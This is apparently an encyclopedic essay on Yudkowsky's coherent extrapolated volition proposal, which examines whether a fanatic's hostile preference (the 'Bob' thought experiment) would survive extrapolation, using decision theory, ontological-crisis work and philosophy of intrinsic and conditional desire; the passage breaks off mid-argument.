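# Coherent extrapolated volition and preferences that survive extrapolation

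## What coherent extrapolated volition is, and the case of Bob

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. The AI would work out what people would agree on wanting if each of them knew more, reasoned better and were more the person they wish to be, and it would act on the result. It would do this instead of obeying its owner or promoting a list of values written by its programmers.

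Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divides building a safe superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) into three problems: keeping its goal stable while it rewrites its own code, choosing a goal worth having, and designing a framework for that goal that does not wipe out humanity by accident. CEV addresses only the second. Yudkowsky thought the third was the hard one, and he warned that people would argue about the second because it was more fun. Anyone discussing CEV therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that engineers can build a machine that reliably does what they specify.

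Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety theory, argues against giving an AI a fixed list of values. Had the ancient Greeks built a superintelligence, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle, and every later generation would have lived under that instruction. A machine whose goals drifted at random would be no better, since most changes are not improvements. The Greeks would have needed to describe in general terms what makes a change of mind an improvement, without knowing what values it would lead to.

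### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky introduced his description with the example of Fred, who faces two boxes, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision* and the sense in which he wants box B his *volition*.

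Yudkowsky gave several grounds for saying that Fred "really" wants box B, even though he asked for box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and will predictably wish that he had chosen differently. He wanted whichever box held the diamond, and if he had known one fact, the diamond's location, he would have asked for box B. Fred's case is easy because these grounds all support the same conclusion. With other people, they can conflict. For example, someone might ask for a thing in full knowledge of the facts and still regret it.

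Fred's wish for box A is an instrumental preference, a preference for something only because the person believes it leads to something else he wants. A fundamental preference is a preference for something for its own sake, as Fred's wish for the diamond may be. New information can easily change an instrumental preference, because the preference rests on a belief that may be false, but it is less obvious how new information could change a fundamental one.

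Yudkowsky then made the example harder. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and he is asked what code a benevolent AI should have. He would need years of education to answer. That education could go in various ways, and the Freds it produced would probably write different programs. The Fred of today might not recognise any of them. Even so, some of his present wishes bear on the question. He would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, though he does not know what either of those is.

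To describe how far such a process can go wrong, Yudkowsky used three rough measures, which he expected to replace with something better:

- *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as he now is. At a short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a long distance he would find it blankly incomprehensible.
- *Spread* is unpredictability: the same person could end up wanting any of several things.
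- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with a man who will not want a banana if he gets one and will complain if he does not.

Yudkowsky thought friends should extrapolate each other's wishes only a very short distance. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people are bad at predicting one another and too eager to meddle for other people's good. Yudkowsky did not apply the same limit to a superintelligence. He thought a wish-granting machine that warned Fred of a fatal mistake and then carried out his order anyway would have done something close to murder. CEV therefore allows the AI, in principle, to act on the wishes of an extrapolated Fred, even if the present Fred would disagree with them. The discussion of hostile preferences below depends on how much disagreement the procedure permits.

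### The definition and its two steps

Yudkowsky defines our coherent extrapolated volition, in deliberately poetic terms, as what we would want if we had more knowledge and quicker minds, were closer to being "the people we wished we were", and had done more of our growing up together. These wishes count only where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes support one another. Under the definition, the AI should also extrapolate and interpret our wishes in the way that we would want it to.

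The definition is easiest to follow as two steps, although Yudkowsky did not number them. Extrapolation turns one person's present preferences into those the person would have under idealised conditions. Combination then turns many people's extrapolated preferences into one choice.

Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. Thinking faster covers any better use of the mind a person already has. For example, a week's extra thought might show a man a simpler way to reach a banana than the contraption of ropes and sticks he had planned. Being more the person one wishes to be brings in second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A man may hate his neighbour and sincerely wish he did not. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to give weight to the wish as well as the hatred, and to check first whether the man would want a given desire to count in his volition at all.

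The phrase about growing up together blurs the line between the steps. People influence one another, sometimes for the better, and Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include those influences rather than model the person each of us would become alone in a padded cell. So in the model, people have already spent a long time together before the AI combines their wishes. This gives a fanatic more chances to soften than studying alone would, though it doesn't guarantee that he will.

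To combine people's extrapolated volitions, Yudkowsky asked for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many extrapolated people and no strong disagreement. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Agreement counts for more when people feel strongly about it or have a more settled philosophy behind it, and muddled opposition counts for less.

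Yudkowsky also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something specific about. Suppose that our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. He thought this would be a fair reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake.

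Ruling out a narrow slice of possible futures takes little consensus, but a prohibition needs more consensus the more futures it rules out. An objection to a single dreadful outcome therefore needs less agreement than an objection to nearly every outcome. Yudkowsky's essay conveys the spirit of the combination rule but doesn't specify the rule itself or give a formula for any of these weights, so quite different procedures could be called versions of CEV.

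### The later restatement

Arbital describes the first step more neatly, as extrapolating a person in three directions. The first is increased knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and there is none in the refrigerator, you bring the lemonade he would have asked for had he looked. The second is increased consideration of arguments. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is reflectivity, which means knowing oneself better and, to some degree, having more control over oneself. A campaigner against green shoes who believes he acts out of goodness might change his mind if a printout of his emotions showed mostly bitterness towards people who wear such shoes.

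In each of these examples, the extra knowledge or insight makes the person easier to live with, but nothing in the three directions ensures that outcome. A person could learn more, hear every argument, understand his own motives clearly, and still want what he wanted before.

The restatement still requires agreement, so the AI acts on what most people, after extrapolation, would predictably want in common. For example, nearly everyone might want not to become raw material for paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings, however long they reflected. The AI would then stop people from being made into paperclips and would not intervene on toppings. Disagreement on some questions is therefore not a problem for CEV. If people turned out to agree on nothing, Arbital recommends suspecting the method of extrapolation before giving up on the idea.

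The scheme is appealing largely because people can accept it before they know its results. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron won't let each other program their own figures into a machine, and neither will be happy with a figure halfway between. But they might agree to let the machine find the answer from the evidence. Similarly, people who disagree about morality might accept a common procedure for deciding what to do, since nobody can give everyone else a good argument for extrapolating only his own volition.

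Arbital describes CEV as the ideal target for people who are already extremely confident that they can align a machine with a complicated goal. It is not a plan for the first powerful AI that anyone builds, because its goal refers to itself, its central terms ("know more", "extrapolate a human") are complicated and value-laden, and its mission has no natural end. A first project should build something that performs limited tasks, and everyone on the project might agree to attempt CEV with their second AI. The objection that CEV is too difficult to implement today therefore does not refute the proposal. The case of Bob raises the more serious objection that CEV would go wrong even if it were implemented perfectly.

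### Bob and Dave

Bob is an invented character from a 2025 exchange beneath an essay by Thomas Cederborg on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He takes morality very seriously and believes that a mind as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to make sure heretics do not escape punishment. The duty comes with the power, so Bob does not think every ordinary person must punish heretics. He considers an AI that neglects this duty unethical. He does not weigh its good deeds against its bad ones, so no later kindness can change his judgment, just as a murderer remains a murderer whatever he does afterwards.

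Bob also cares a great deal about who decides the fate of the world. He thinks a future in which an unethical AI decides it is worse than one with no such AI, however much he himself would gain. Heretics go unpunished in both futures, but he objects more to the first because a powerful being is in charge and fails in its duty to punish them.

Dave, whom Bob counts as a heretic, objects strongly to punishment, perhaps because it would hurt and perhaps on moral principle. If the AI punishes Dave, he would rather nobody had built it, and if it leaves him alone, Bob would rather nobody had built it. So Bob and Dave can't both prefer a powerful AI, however clever, to no AI.

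The commenter who devised Bob deliberately gave him common attitudes. Many people would condemn a firefighter who walked past a burning house with a family inside. Many think less of someone who stays on good terms with a wrongdoer, and many, for reasons beyond their own safety, dread the wrong people coming to power. Bob combines these attitudes and holds them with unusual rigidity. The commenter conceded this but replied that a population of billions needs to contain only one such person. Variants of Bob appeared later in the exchange. In *All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies*, Randall found the objections of one successor, Bob2, much less convincing than those of the original Bob, so the original's objections are the ones to answer.

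Another commenter gave several reasons to think that Bob's preference would not survive extrapolation. But if extrapolation does not stop Bob from "valuing the existence of a non-torturing AI at negative infinity", the commenter wrote, "I think that is fatal to all forms of CEV". In that case, the commenter thought, the important thing would be to fail gracefully, without creating an AI that tortures people.

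A value of negative infinity means that no finite amount of any other good could outweigh the harm. The critic introduced that expression. Bob's inventor had described a ranking without numbers, in which the unethical AI came below having no AI at all. He even allowed that Bob might think a big enough cheque could make up for almost any other wrong.

The comment also applies its claim to "all forms" of CEV, although the exchange concerned one variant. In that variant, the AI may do only what leaves nobody worse off, by that person's own preferences, than they would be in a world without the AI, so one Bob and one Dave are enough to forbid everything. Yudkowsky's original version weighs the strength and number of objections and gives no individual a veto, so extending the claim to all forms needs an argument, which the comment did not supply.

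Whether Bob's preference would make CEV fail depends on three questions. Does extrapolation remove the preference? If not, does it matter whether his opposition is infinite or just very strong? And does a preference like his block every rule for combining what people want, or only some?

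## What extrapolation changes in one person's preferences

Extrapolation might change what Bob believes, what he values, or both. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, separates the two in a standard formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(s)·u(a,s)

Here *a* is an action and *s* is a state, one of the ways the world might be. P(s) is the probability the person gives to that state, and his utility, u(a,s), measures how much he would value the result of taking that action in that state. The action's expected utility, EU(a), is the sum of P(s) × u(a,s) over all the states. A rational person takes the action with the highest expected utility.

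Suppose Fred is 70% sure that the diamond is in box A rather than box B, and values a diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0. His expected utility is then 0.7 if he asks for box A and 0.3 if he asks for box B. Once he learns that the diamond is in box B, these figures become 0 and 1, because his probabilities P have changed while his utility function u has stayed the same.

Yudkowsky did not describe CEV in these terms, and real minds don't divide as neatly into P and u. The same act can come from a strange value or a mistake, so anyone who infers a person's values from their behaviour has to assume something about how well that person reasons. Still, the formula is useful for testing whether each part of extrapolation changes only P or can also change u.

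### Knowing more

In this operation, the AI replaces the person's probabilities with its own, better ones. A reply beneath *CEV*, a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, explains how that might work for someone who won't listen. The AI would model what a fundamentalist would choose if he expected the same consequences from each course of action as the AI does, rather than tell a simulated version of him that God does not exist and record his angry response.

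On this account, extrapolation can correct a false belief even when the person refuses to question it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition in this case muddled.

The formula can also be applied to Bob, using invented numbers. Let *p* be the probability Bob gives to the religious doctrine that Dave denies. Having no AI is worth 0 to Bob. An AI that leaves Dave alone is worth −100 if the doctrine is true, because a heretic then escapes. If the doctrine is false, Dave has done nothing wrong and the AI is worth +10 for its other benefits. Its expected utility is 10 − 110*p*, which is above zero only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. This Bob could come to accept the AI by learning that the doctrine is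 false. Another Bob might think Dave deserves punishment for abandoning his community's faith, even if that faith is false. For him the AI is worth −100 in either case, so no change in *p* would lead him to accept it.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another LessWrong post, argues that knowledge changes a person's values. In its example, a hunter-gatherer wants to kill many animals and become chief, but had he grown up elsewhere, he might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. The post concludes that knowledge creates some fundamental preferences and deletes others, so there is nothing a person "really" wants.

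One reader answered that most of these goals are instrumental. Mathematicians usually try to settle a conjecture because they enjoy the puzzle or hope for status, and the hunter wanted status too. The post also points out that people don't watch a film they already know. Another reader replied that the AI would ask the extrapolated person what his earlier, more ignorant self should want, not what he wants now, and people happily recommend films they don't want to see again.

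These replies deal with most of the post's examples, but they do not rule out that experience sometimes changes what someone wants for its own sake. An extrapolation that supplies many years of new experience is more like a second upbringing than like learning what is in a box.

### Thinking faster

Here the person gets more time and brainpower but no new facts. He can find better means to his ends and work out what his values imply. Bob might discover that his rule condemns his own daughter, or that his ancestors would have burned him for his present creed. He would then have to revise one of the conflicting values, and u might change, but the extra time and brainpower do not determine which value he revises.

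Extrapolation need not make anyone kinder. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* states the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and compares it with David Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent. The thesis concerns all possible agents, of which humans are a small and similar group. It therefore leaves open whether all well-informed humans would converge, but it rules out relying on intelligence alone to make them do so.

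Bob's inventor argued that Bob has very little reasoning for faster thought to examine. Bob feels directly that a lenient AI is unethical, the way many people feel about one particular outrage. He doesn't derive this verdict from a general principle, so longer reflection can't expose a false premise behind it. But a conviction without supporting reasons is hard to defend when it conflicts with something else Bob cares about, such as his daughter. How stable Bob is under reflection therefore depends on the rest of his character, which the thought experiment barely describes.

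### Being more the person one wishes to be

Yudkowsky's main example of a hostile wish that extrapolation removes is Fred's wish to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody.

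The AI then extrapolates that Fred's wish to be free of hatred grows stronger over the years, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. With his hatred reduced, the extrapolated Fred repudiates the plan to kill Steve and is horrified that he ever had it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing.

Fred learns his own motive in this story, but that knowledge alone would not have been enough to change his wish. A man who saw nothing wrong with killing out of hatred could accept the same report on his mind and still want to kill Steve. Fred loses the wish because of a second-order desire he already had, together with his belief about hatred. In terms of the formula, his u changes in a direction he had chosen for himself.

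Bob has no such desire. He does not regret his hostility to heretics or hide it from himself behind a better-sounding reason. If the AI checks whether he wants this hostility to count in his volition, he says yes. Becoming more the person he wishes to be could even make him harsher. Suppose Bob has a soft spot for Dave, whom he has known since school, and regards it as a weakness. He would then lose the soft spot.

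A comment beneath Armstrong's post suggests a different test, meant for heroin addicts, which is whether the person would agree in retrospect that removing the craving, while changing little else, was an improvement. Bob might well lose his hostility under this test, since a Bob who no longer minded heretics would probably be glad not to mind them. But the test is too easy to pass, because Dave might be equally content after losing his attachment to his own beliefs. Fred's case is more convincing because he already wants to stop hating Steve while he still hates him.

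### Growing up together

The last operation adds other people, though Yudkowsky allowed the model to leave out influences not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. Other people can change both P and u. Bob would hear Dave's side, which can change his P, and he might also grow fond of Dave, which would change his u.

Bob might only learn to be civil to Dave. Another comment beneath Armstrong's post distinguishes convergence of behaviour, which social pressure produces quickly, from convergence of values, which is slower and harder to control. Neighbours can live peacefully side by side for decades while disagreeing about damnation. CEV would draw on Bob's values, and his good manners toward Dave are weak evidence of what he would want a superintelligence to do with Dave.

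The people Bob meets in the simulation also affect the result. If the designers surround him with gentle people because they want a gentle Bob, they have partly chosen the result themselves. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated, and Bob may regard long exposure to charming people he considers heretics as corruption.

### How the three measures treat a settled wish

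In Yudkowsky's proposal, a wish has less influence on what the AI does if its extrapolation has more spread (unpredictability), muddle (self-contradiction) or distance (how hard the result is to explain to the present person).

Spread, muddle and distance detect unreliable extrapolations but not cruelty, so a settled hostile wish scores low on all three. If Bob wants heretics punished in nearly every future the AI can foresee, spread is low. Muddle is low because he does not contradict himself. Distance is low because the present Bob would agree with the result at once, which puts it close to what Yudkowsky calls "ground zero", the person's actual decision.

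They may even favour the hostile Bob over a forgiving one. Fred's volition without the murder is at medium distance, meaning he would need a long education before it seemed obvious to him. A Bob who had come to forgive heretics would be at least as far from the present Bob, who would find him appalling. That distance would count against the forgiving Bob if the AI had to choose between him and a nearer, hostile one.

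Yudkowsky wanted these discounts to weaken demands for action faster than they weaken warnings. Bob's preference contains both a demand that the AI punish Dave and a warning against building an AI that won't. If his volition were chaotic, the demand would fade before the warning. If humanity's volition as a whole were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess.

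### The order of arguments

Marcello, a LessWrong commenter, doubted that extrapolation would give a definite answer. Which arguments a person comes to trust can depend on when he hears them and what mood he is in. If Bob hears a moving case for mercy in his first simulated year, he may interpret all the theology he reads later based on it. Another Bob, starting from the same brain, might read the theology first and learn to see mercy as a temptation. Experiments would have to determine how large such effects are in real people, but the objection holds as long as small differences sometimes lead to different values.

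Yudkowsky replied that a friendly AI should act only where coherence exists. Order effects then appear as spread, and a wish that survives only some orderings loses influence. A reader of *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* added that dependence on many circumstances makes the question harder, because the AI has to consider many cases instead of one, but that such dependence is not chaos.

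Another commenter accepted the chaos but thought it harmless. The commenter imagined a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, living together comfortably and debating until a large supermajority of them supported a plan. A slightly different start might lead to a different plan, but the commenter would be content with one picked at random. The example is reassuring mostly because it uses Christiano, and it would be less so with a thousand copies of Bob, even if they reached a supermajority sooner.

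Order dependence could weaken Bob's hostile wish if he forgives Dave in half of his simulated lives. But Yudkowsky gave no rule for turning a mixture of lives into one preference, and under a procedure that lets any single person block the AI, a few hostile lives might be enough for Bob to block it. The number of people matters too. If a thousand people share Bob's outlook and each independently has a 99% chance of softening, the chance that all of them soften is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Independence is a strong assumption, since one discovery about the universe might change all their minds together. One participant in the exchange about Bob gave only a 20% chance that beliefs like his would not survive extrapolation, and called the figure unstable.

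In his own post, Armstrong argues that CEV makes agreement harder by extrapolating people's preferences before looking for coherence among them. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may all be kind neighbours, because ideology has little effect on everyday conduct. If they could redesign the universe, ideology would matter most, and each would want a universe that the others would find hellish. They would move closer to those ideals as they became more like the people they wish to be. Armstrong would rather find the coherent volition of present-day humanity first and extrapolate it afterwards.

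The reply about loading the AI's expectations into the human model also addresses this. If the model makes people respond to concrete situations they would live through, grand ideals influence them less. Bob would face Dave's punishment in detail rather than as a point of doctrine, and some fanatics would flinch at that. Armstrong's reversed order has a drawback here, because Bob would enter the combination with all his factual mistakes uncorrected.

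### When nobody is a heretic

One of the first replies to the person who invented the Bob example suggested that Bob's preference might not refer to anything once his picture of the universe is corrected. If there is no God and no true doctrine about God, perhaps nobody is a heretic, and an AI that leaves Dave alone isn't neglecting any duty.

A comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good* distinguishes two claims that are conflated in the suggestion. "Hell exists" is a factual claim that better information could refute. People can still hold the moral position that "heretics deserve eternal torture" after they stop believing in hell, but someone has to decide what "heretics" means under the revised view of the world.

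De Blanc (2011) formalizes this problem mathematically in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model of the world. An agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model, and its goal may have no clear meaning. Colthurst (2013) illustrates the same problem with a robot that wakes up to find that a different set of states describes the universe better.

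De Blanc starts with a utility function U defined on the states of the old model. He looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states, and gives each new state s the utility of the old state it maps to, U(φ(s)). The map can be uncertain. If it sends a new state to two old states with probability one half each, the new state gets the average of their utilities.

De Blanc chooses the map by measuring how well each model can stand in for the other. His method translates a state in the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. A computer searches for translations that make the total mismatch as small as possible, without using the names of the states.

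De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best result of ten searches matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent should therefore still stand at the right-hand end, as most people would have guessed. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would be impractical for large models. He noted that humans face such crises too and recommended finding out how they deal with them.

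Dave's case is harder than the corridor because it has no obvious answer. In the new model, Dave denies a false doctrine. Bob's old model had separate categories for heretics and innocent people, and Dave could be translated into either. With the invented numbers from before, an AI that spares Dave is worth −100 to Bob if Dave counts as a heretic and +10 if he counts as innocent. An even split gives −45, so Bob still objects. He would accept the AI only if the translation gave more than 10/11 of the weight to innocence. De Blanc's criterion would probably favor translating Dave as a heretic, since Dave says and does everything that Bob's old model predicted of one.

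A person who loses a belief can revise the values that rested on it in several ways. LessWrong commenters discussed someone whose values almost all rest on making dead ancestors happy, and who learns that the ancestors no longer exist. He might keep only the few values that had another basis, keep them all but no longer for the ancestors' sake, or keep a more abstract idea of what would please the ancestors. He might also keep most of his values and revise only the ones that ancestor worship had distorted. Similarly, if Bob learned that God does not exist, he could stop believing in heresy, or he could decide that Dave deserves punishment for defying what God would have commanded if God had existed.

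Dropping the concept is therefore one of several possible translations, and the facts about the universe do not determine which to use. One commenter proposed that an AI should adjust people's concepts in ways they would endorse on reflection, which leaves much of the choice to Bob. The person who devised the Bob example thought that Bob's values need not change even if an objectively correct morality were discovered that conflicted with them. Bob might only need a new word for the lenient AI that he used to call unethical. Similarly, Yudkowsky's Fred stops believing in celestial beings but still wants to be free of hatred. If a procedure lets Fred keep this kind wish after he loses the belief, it would need a further reason to remove Bob's cruel wish.

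## Instrumental, conditional and fundamental preferences

Some preferences disappear when a person gives up the belief that led to them, while others remain. For example, a cleric and his neighbour might both want heretics punished, but only one of them would still want this after giving up the belief that led to it.

The cleric thinks God may ruin the harvest if the town tolerates heresy. He gives a 0.6 probability that punishing the heretics would prevent this loss, and preventing it is worth 100 to him. He also dislikes the heretics' suffering, which he values at −20. Punishing them is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = +40 to him, and leaving them alone is worth 0, so he wants them punished. Extrapolation then corrects his probability to 0, which makes punishment worth −20, and he no longer wants it. Any probability below 0.2 would have had the same effect.

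The neighbour has the same beliefs and the same dislike of suffering, but he also puts a value of 30 on heretics getting what he thinks they deserve. After the correction he still wants punishment, but less than before. A third townsman puts a value of only 10 on the punishment itself.

| | Value of the punishment itself | Total at probability 0.6 | Total at probability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleric | 0 | +40 | −20 |
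| Neighbour | 30 | +70 | +10 |
| Third townsman | 10 | +50 | −10 |

The cleric's preference is instrumental, because he wants punishment only for what he believes it leads to. The neighbour has the same instrumental preference and also a fundamental one. Better information about harvests changes the 0.6 and any term multiplied by it, but not the 30.

The third townsman and the cleric both give up the punishment, so an observer could miss that only the cleric cared solely about the harvest. If someone proposed a milder punishment whose suffering counted as −5, the townsman would want it (10 − 5 = +5) and the cleric would not. A hostile wish can therefore disappear under extrapolation while the fundamental preference behind it remains but is outweighed for now.

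This limit applies well beyond CEV. Many philosophers define a person's good as whatever he would desire under ideal conditions. Murphy (1999) found a "remarkable consensus" among them that those conditions include better information. Better information alone would change the cleric's mind but not his neighbour's. Of the writers Murphy quoted, only Peter Railton also appealed to second-order desires.

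Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a general principle that would explain why. Reasoning can change someone's desires only if it starts from another desire. The cleric starts from his desire for a good harvest, so a discovery about harvests affects his desire to punish. The neighbour's 30 does not rest on a further desire. The principle covers only reasoning, so he might still change in some other way, such as by growing fond of a heretic.

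### Preferences that depend on a condition

Philosophers often call fundamental preferences "intrinsic", which makes it easy to confuse two questions that Korsgaard (1996) separates in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983. One is whether we value a thing for its own sake or as a means. The other is whether the thing has its value in itself or gets it from another source. We can value something for its own sake even if its value comes from another source.

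Her best-known example is a mink coat, which Tucker quotes and criticises in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. People who want a mink coat won't accept a plastic parka instead, even a warmer one, so they don't want the coat merely to keep warm. Yet nobody would care about coats at all if people did not feel the cold.

Immanuel Kant's view of happiness is closer to Bob's case. Kant held that we value happiness for its own sake but that it is good only in someone with a good will. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, considers several explanations. One is that happiness might help a good person do his duty, which would make its value instrumental. Korsgaard's is that happiness becomes good because a good person chooses it. Langton thinks Kant's main reason was that happiness is good when the person deserves it. That makes its value conditional but not instrumental. Someone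 who believes in retribution can likewise think that suffering is good when deserved, even if it serves no further purpose.

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley gave an account of conditional desires in *Desires* (2008). According to *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a philosophy blog post, they take a desire to connect a person with two propositions, the desire's object and the condition on which it applies. Suppose someone wants an ice cream later if he still feels like one, but later he doesn't feel like one and has none. His desire has been cancelled rather than satisfied or thwarted, like a bet called off because the race did not take place.

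Promises work in a similar way. Suppose Ann wants her brother to visit their mother on Sunday if he promised to, because she thinks people should keep their promises. If he made no promise, she does not mind whether he goes. Her preference depends on the promise, but she does not want the visit as a means to something else. She would want him to keep his word even if their mother had forgotten the promise and nobody would ever find out he had broken it.

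The utility formula can represent this without a forecast. Ann gives a low utility to the state in which her brother promised but stayed at home, and a neutral one to the state in which he stayed at home without promising. A utility function ranks whole situations, so the same act can have a different utility in different situations.

A conditional desire is easy to mistake for a desire for two things together. The blog post discusses someone who wants tea with sugar and is disappointed to find that there is no sugar. His disappointment shows that he wanted both, so the lack of sugar thwarts his desire instead of cancelling it. The same test applies to someone who wants heretics punished. If he would be sorry to learn that there are no heretics, he wants there to be heretics and wants to see them punished. If he would be relieved, his desire is conditional on their existence.

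A man who answers with relief may still prefer punished heresy to unpunished heresy, even though he has no appetite for punishment. A reader of the post remarked that, if he had a painful and fatal disease, he would prefer a quick death to a slow one, though he has no desire to die quickly. The post's author had asked what a desire involves beyond a preference, and Bradley replied that it takes something "warmer", such as an urge. The preference may be enough for CEV, since a man with no urge to punish could still rank a lenient AI below no AI.

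In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2020) doubts that we need McDaniel and Bradley's category of cancelled desires. Suppose Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and eats anyway to avoid offending his host. McDaniel and Bradley think it plainly wrong to say that this satisfies his earlier desire. Shaw replies that "satisfied" has several senses. Tom did eat, as he had wanted, but eating did not end his desire, as it normally would. Shaw argues that separating these senses solves the puzzle, and that desires need only one object. Neither side treats a desire as instrumental merely because it lapses when circumstances change.

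Tom's desire is of a kind that the philosopher Derek Parfit described as implicitly conditional on its own persistence. Even while hungry, Tom wants his future self to eat only if he still feels like it. Moral convictions are usually different. If someone asks Bob whether Dave should be punished even if Bob becomes forgiving, Bob will say yes and add that the forgiving Bob would be wrong. From Bob's present point of view, an extrapolation that softened him would therefore defeat his wish rather than cancel it.

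### Three arguments against Bob's objection

In the LessWrong exchange, a critic of the Bob example argued that several facts about Bob showed that his objection to a lenient AI would not last. Thomas Cederborg, who had devised Bob, answered him. (The critic also thought that Bob would accept a price, and that heresy might turn out to have no meaning.)

One critic argued that heretics already go unpunished, so Bob loses nothing under a lenient AI that leaves Dave as free as he is today. This would settle the matter for a man who cared only about how many heretics escape, since that number would be the same with or without the AI, and he would accept the AI for its other benefits. Cederborg replied that Bob cares about who decides the fate of the world, and an unethical AI decides it in only one of the two futures. Because the critic kept Dave's treatment the same in both, the comparison isolates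 what Bob objects to, which is the AI's conduct.

The critic next argued that Bob's objection to a lenient AI must be instrumental, because he would not object if there were no heretics. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, because Ann's preference also disappears when there is no promise and is still fundamental.

The cleric and his neighbour show the error more directly. In a town without heretics, neither would want to punish anyone. Removing the heretics therefore shows that a person's preference depends on there being heretics, but not whether he fears for the harvest or values retribution.

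To show that Bob's objection is instrumental, the critic would have to name what else Bob hopes to get or avoid, and show that he would drop the objection if he could get or avoid it some other way. For example, if Bob objects because he fears that a lenient AI will go on to corrupt his children, learning that it won't would reassure him. Cederborg answered that Bob's position doesn't need such a reason. He accepted that a fear of the wrong people winning can be entirely instrumental, but thought that in some people it might become a value they hold for its own sake.

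If it does harden, its origin does not make it instrumental again. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss an admirer of Princess Diana who treasures one of her dresses. He may have come to value the dress because he wanted to feel connected to Diana, but he may now value it for its own sake. Likewise, people may have come to hate lenient rulers because such rulers once let dangerous men go free. Telling Bob this history would not show him that he had miscalculated anything.

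Tucker criticizes examples like the dress, arguing that it is valuable only because Diana's life was. Its value is therefore derived, and it cannot be valuable for its own sake. Someone could say the same about Bob's objection, which plausibly derives from his view that Dave deserves punishment. In that case the objection is not fundamental in the strictest sense. But Tucker classes the value of things like the dress as sentimental, and a derived attitude of this kind still does not rest on a prediction about effects. Langton's Rudolph, for example, values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage and not for anything the ring does. To drop his objection, Bob would have to change his view of what Dave deserves, and that view may be fundamental.

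The last of the three arguments was that fanatics and heretics already trade to their mutual benefit, so it is unclear why Bob should find an AI that benefits both intolerable. The critic had earlier described nine heretics and one fanatic with a button that makes up to twenty cakes. The fanatic likes each cake he gets as much as he dislikes each cake a heretic gets. If he takes eleven and each heretic takes one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2, each heretic gains 1, and nobody is tortured.

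Cederborg's description of Bob supplies an answer. Bob thinks great power brings a duty to punish, so he can buy bread from Dave and still object to an AI that spares Dave. His complaint is about a ruler's failure of duty. The fanatic with the cakes, by contrast, minds every benefit a heretic receives, though enough cake of his own can make up for it.

Bob's attitude to governments would be better evidence than his shopping. Many states have the power to punish heresy and choose not to. If Bob lives contentedly under one of them, he already tolerates a powerful authority that leaves Dave alone. He could answer that no government controls the whole future, and Cederborg's account allows him to draw the line there. But if he has never objected to a government's leniency toward heretics, we have little reason to expect him to object absolutely to the same leniency in an AI.

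### Is there a chain of reasoning to correct?

After these replies the critic tried to set out Bob's morality as a series of claims:

1. Dave deserves punishment.
2. Everyone must punish those who deserve it, if they can.
3. Anyone who fails in any moral requirement is unethical.
4. Nobody may create an unethical agent that determines the fate of the world.
5. No amount of good can make up for a single forbidden act.

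Extrapolation could undermine a morality like this at several points. Bob might notice, for example, that claim 3 commits him to condemning nearly everyone he admires, including himself. If he gave up that claim, he would no longer have grounds for his verdict on the AI.

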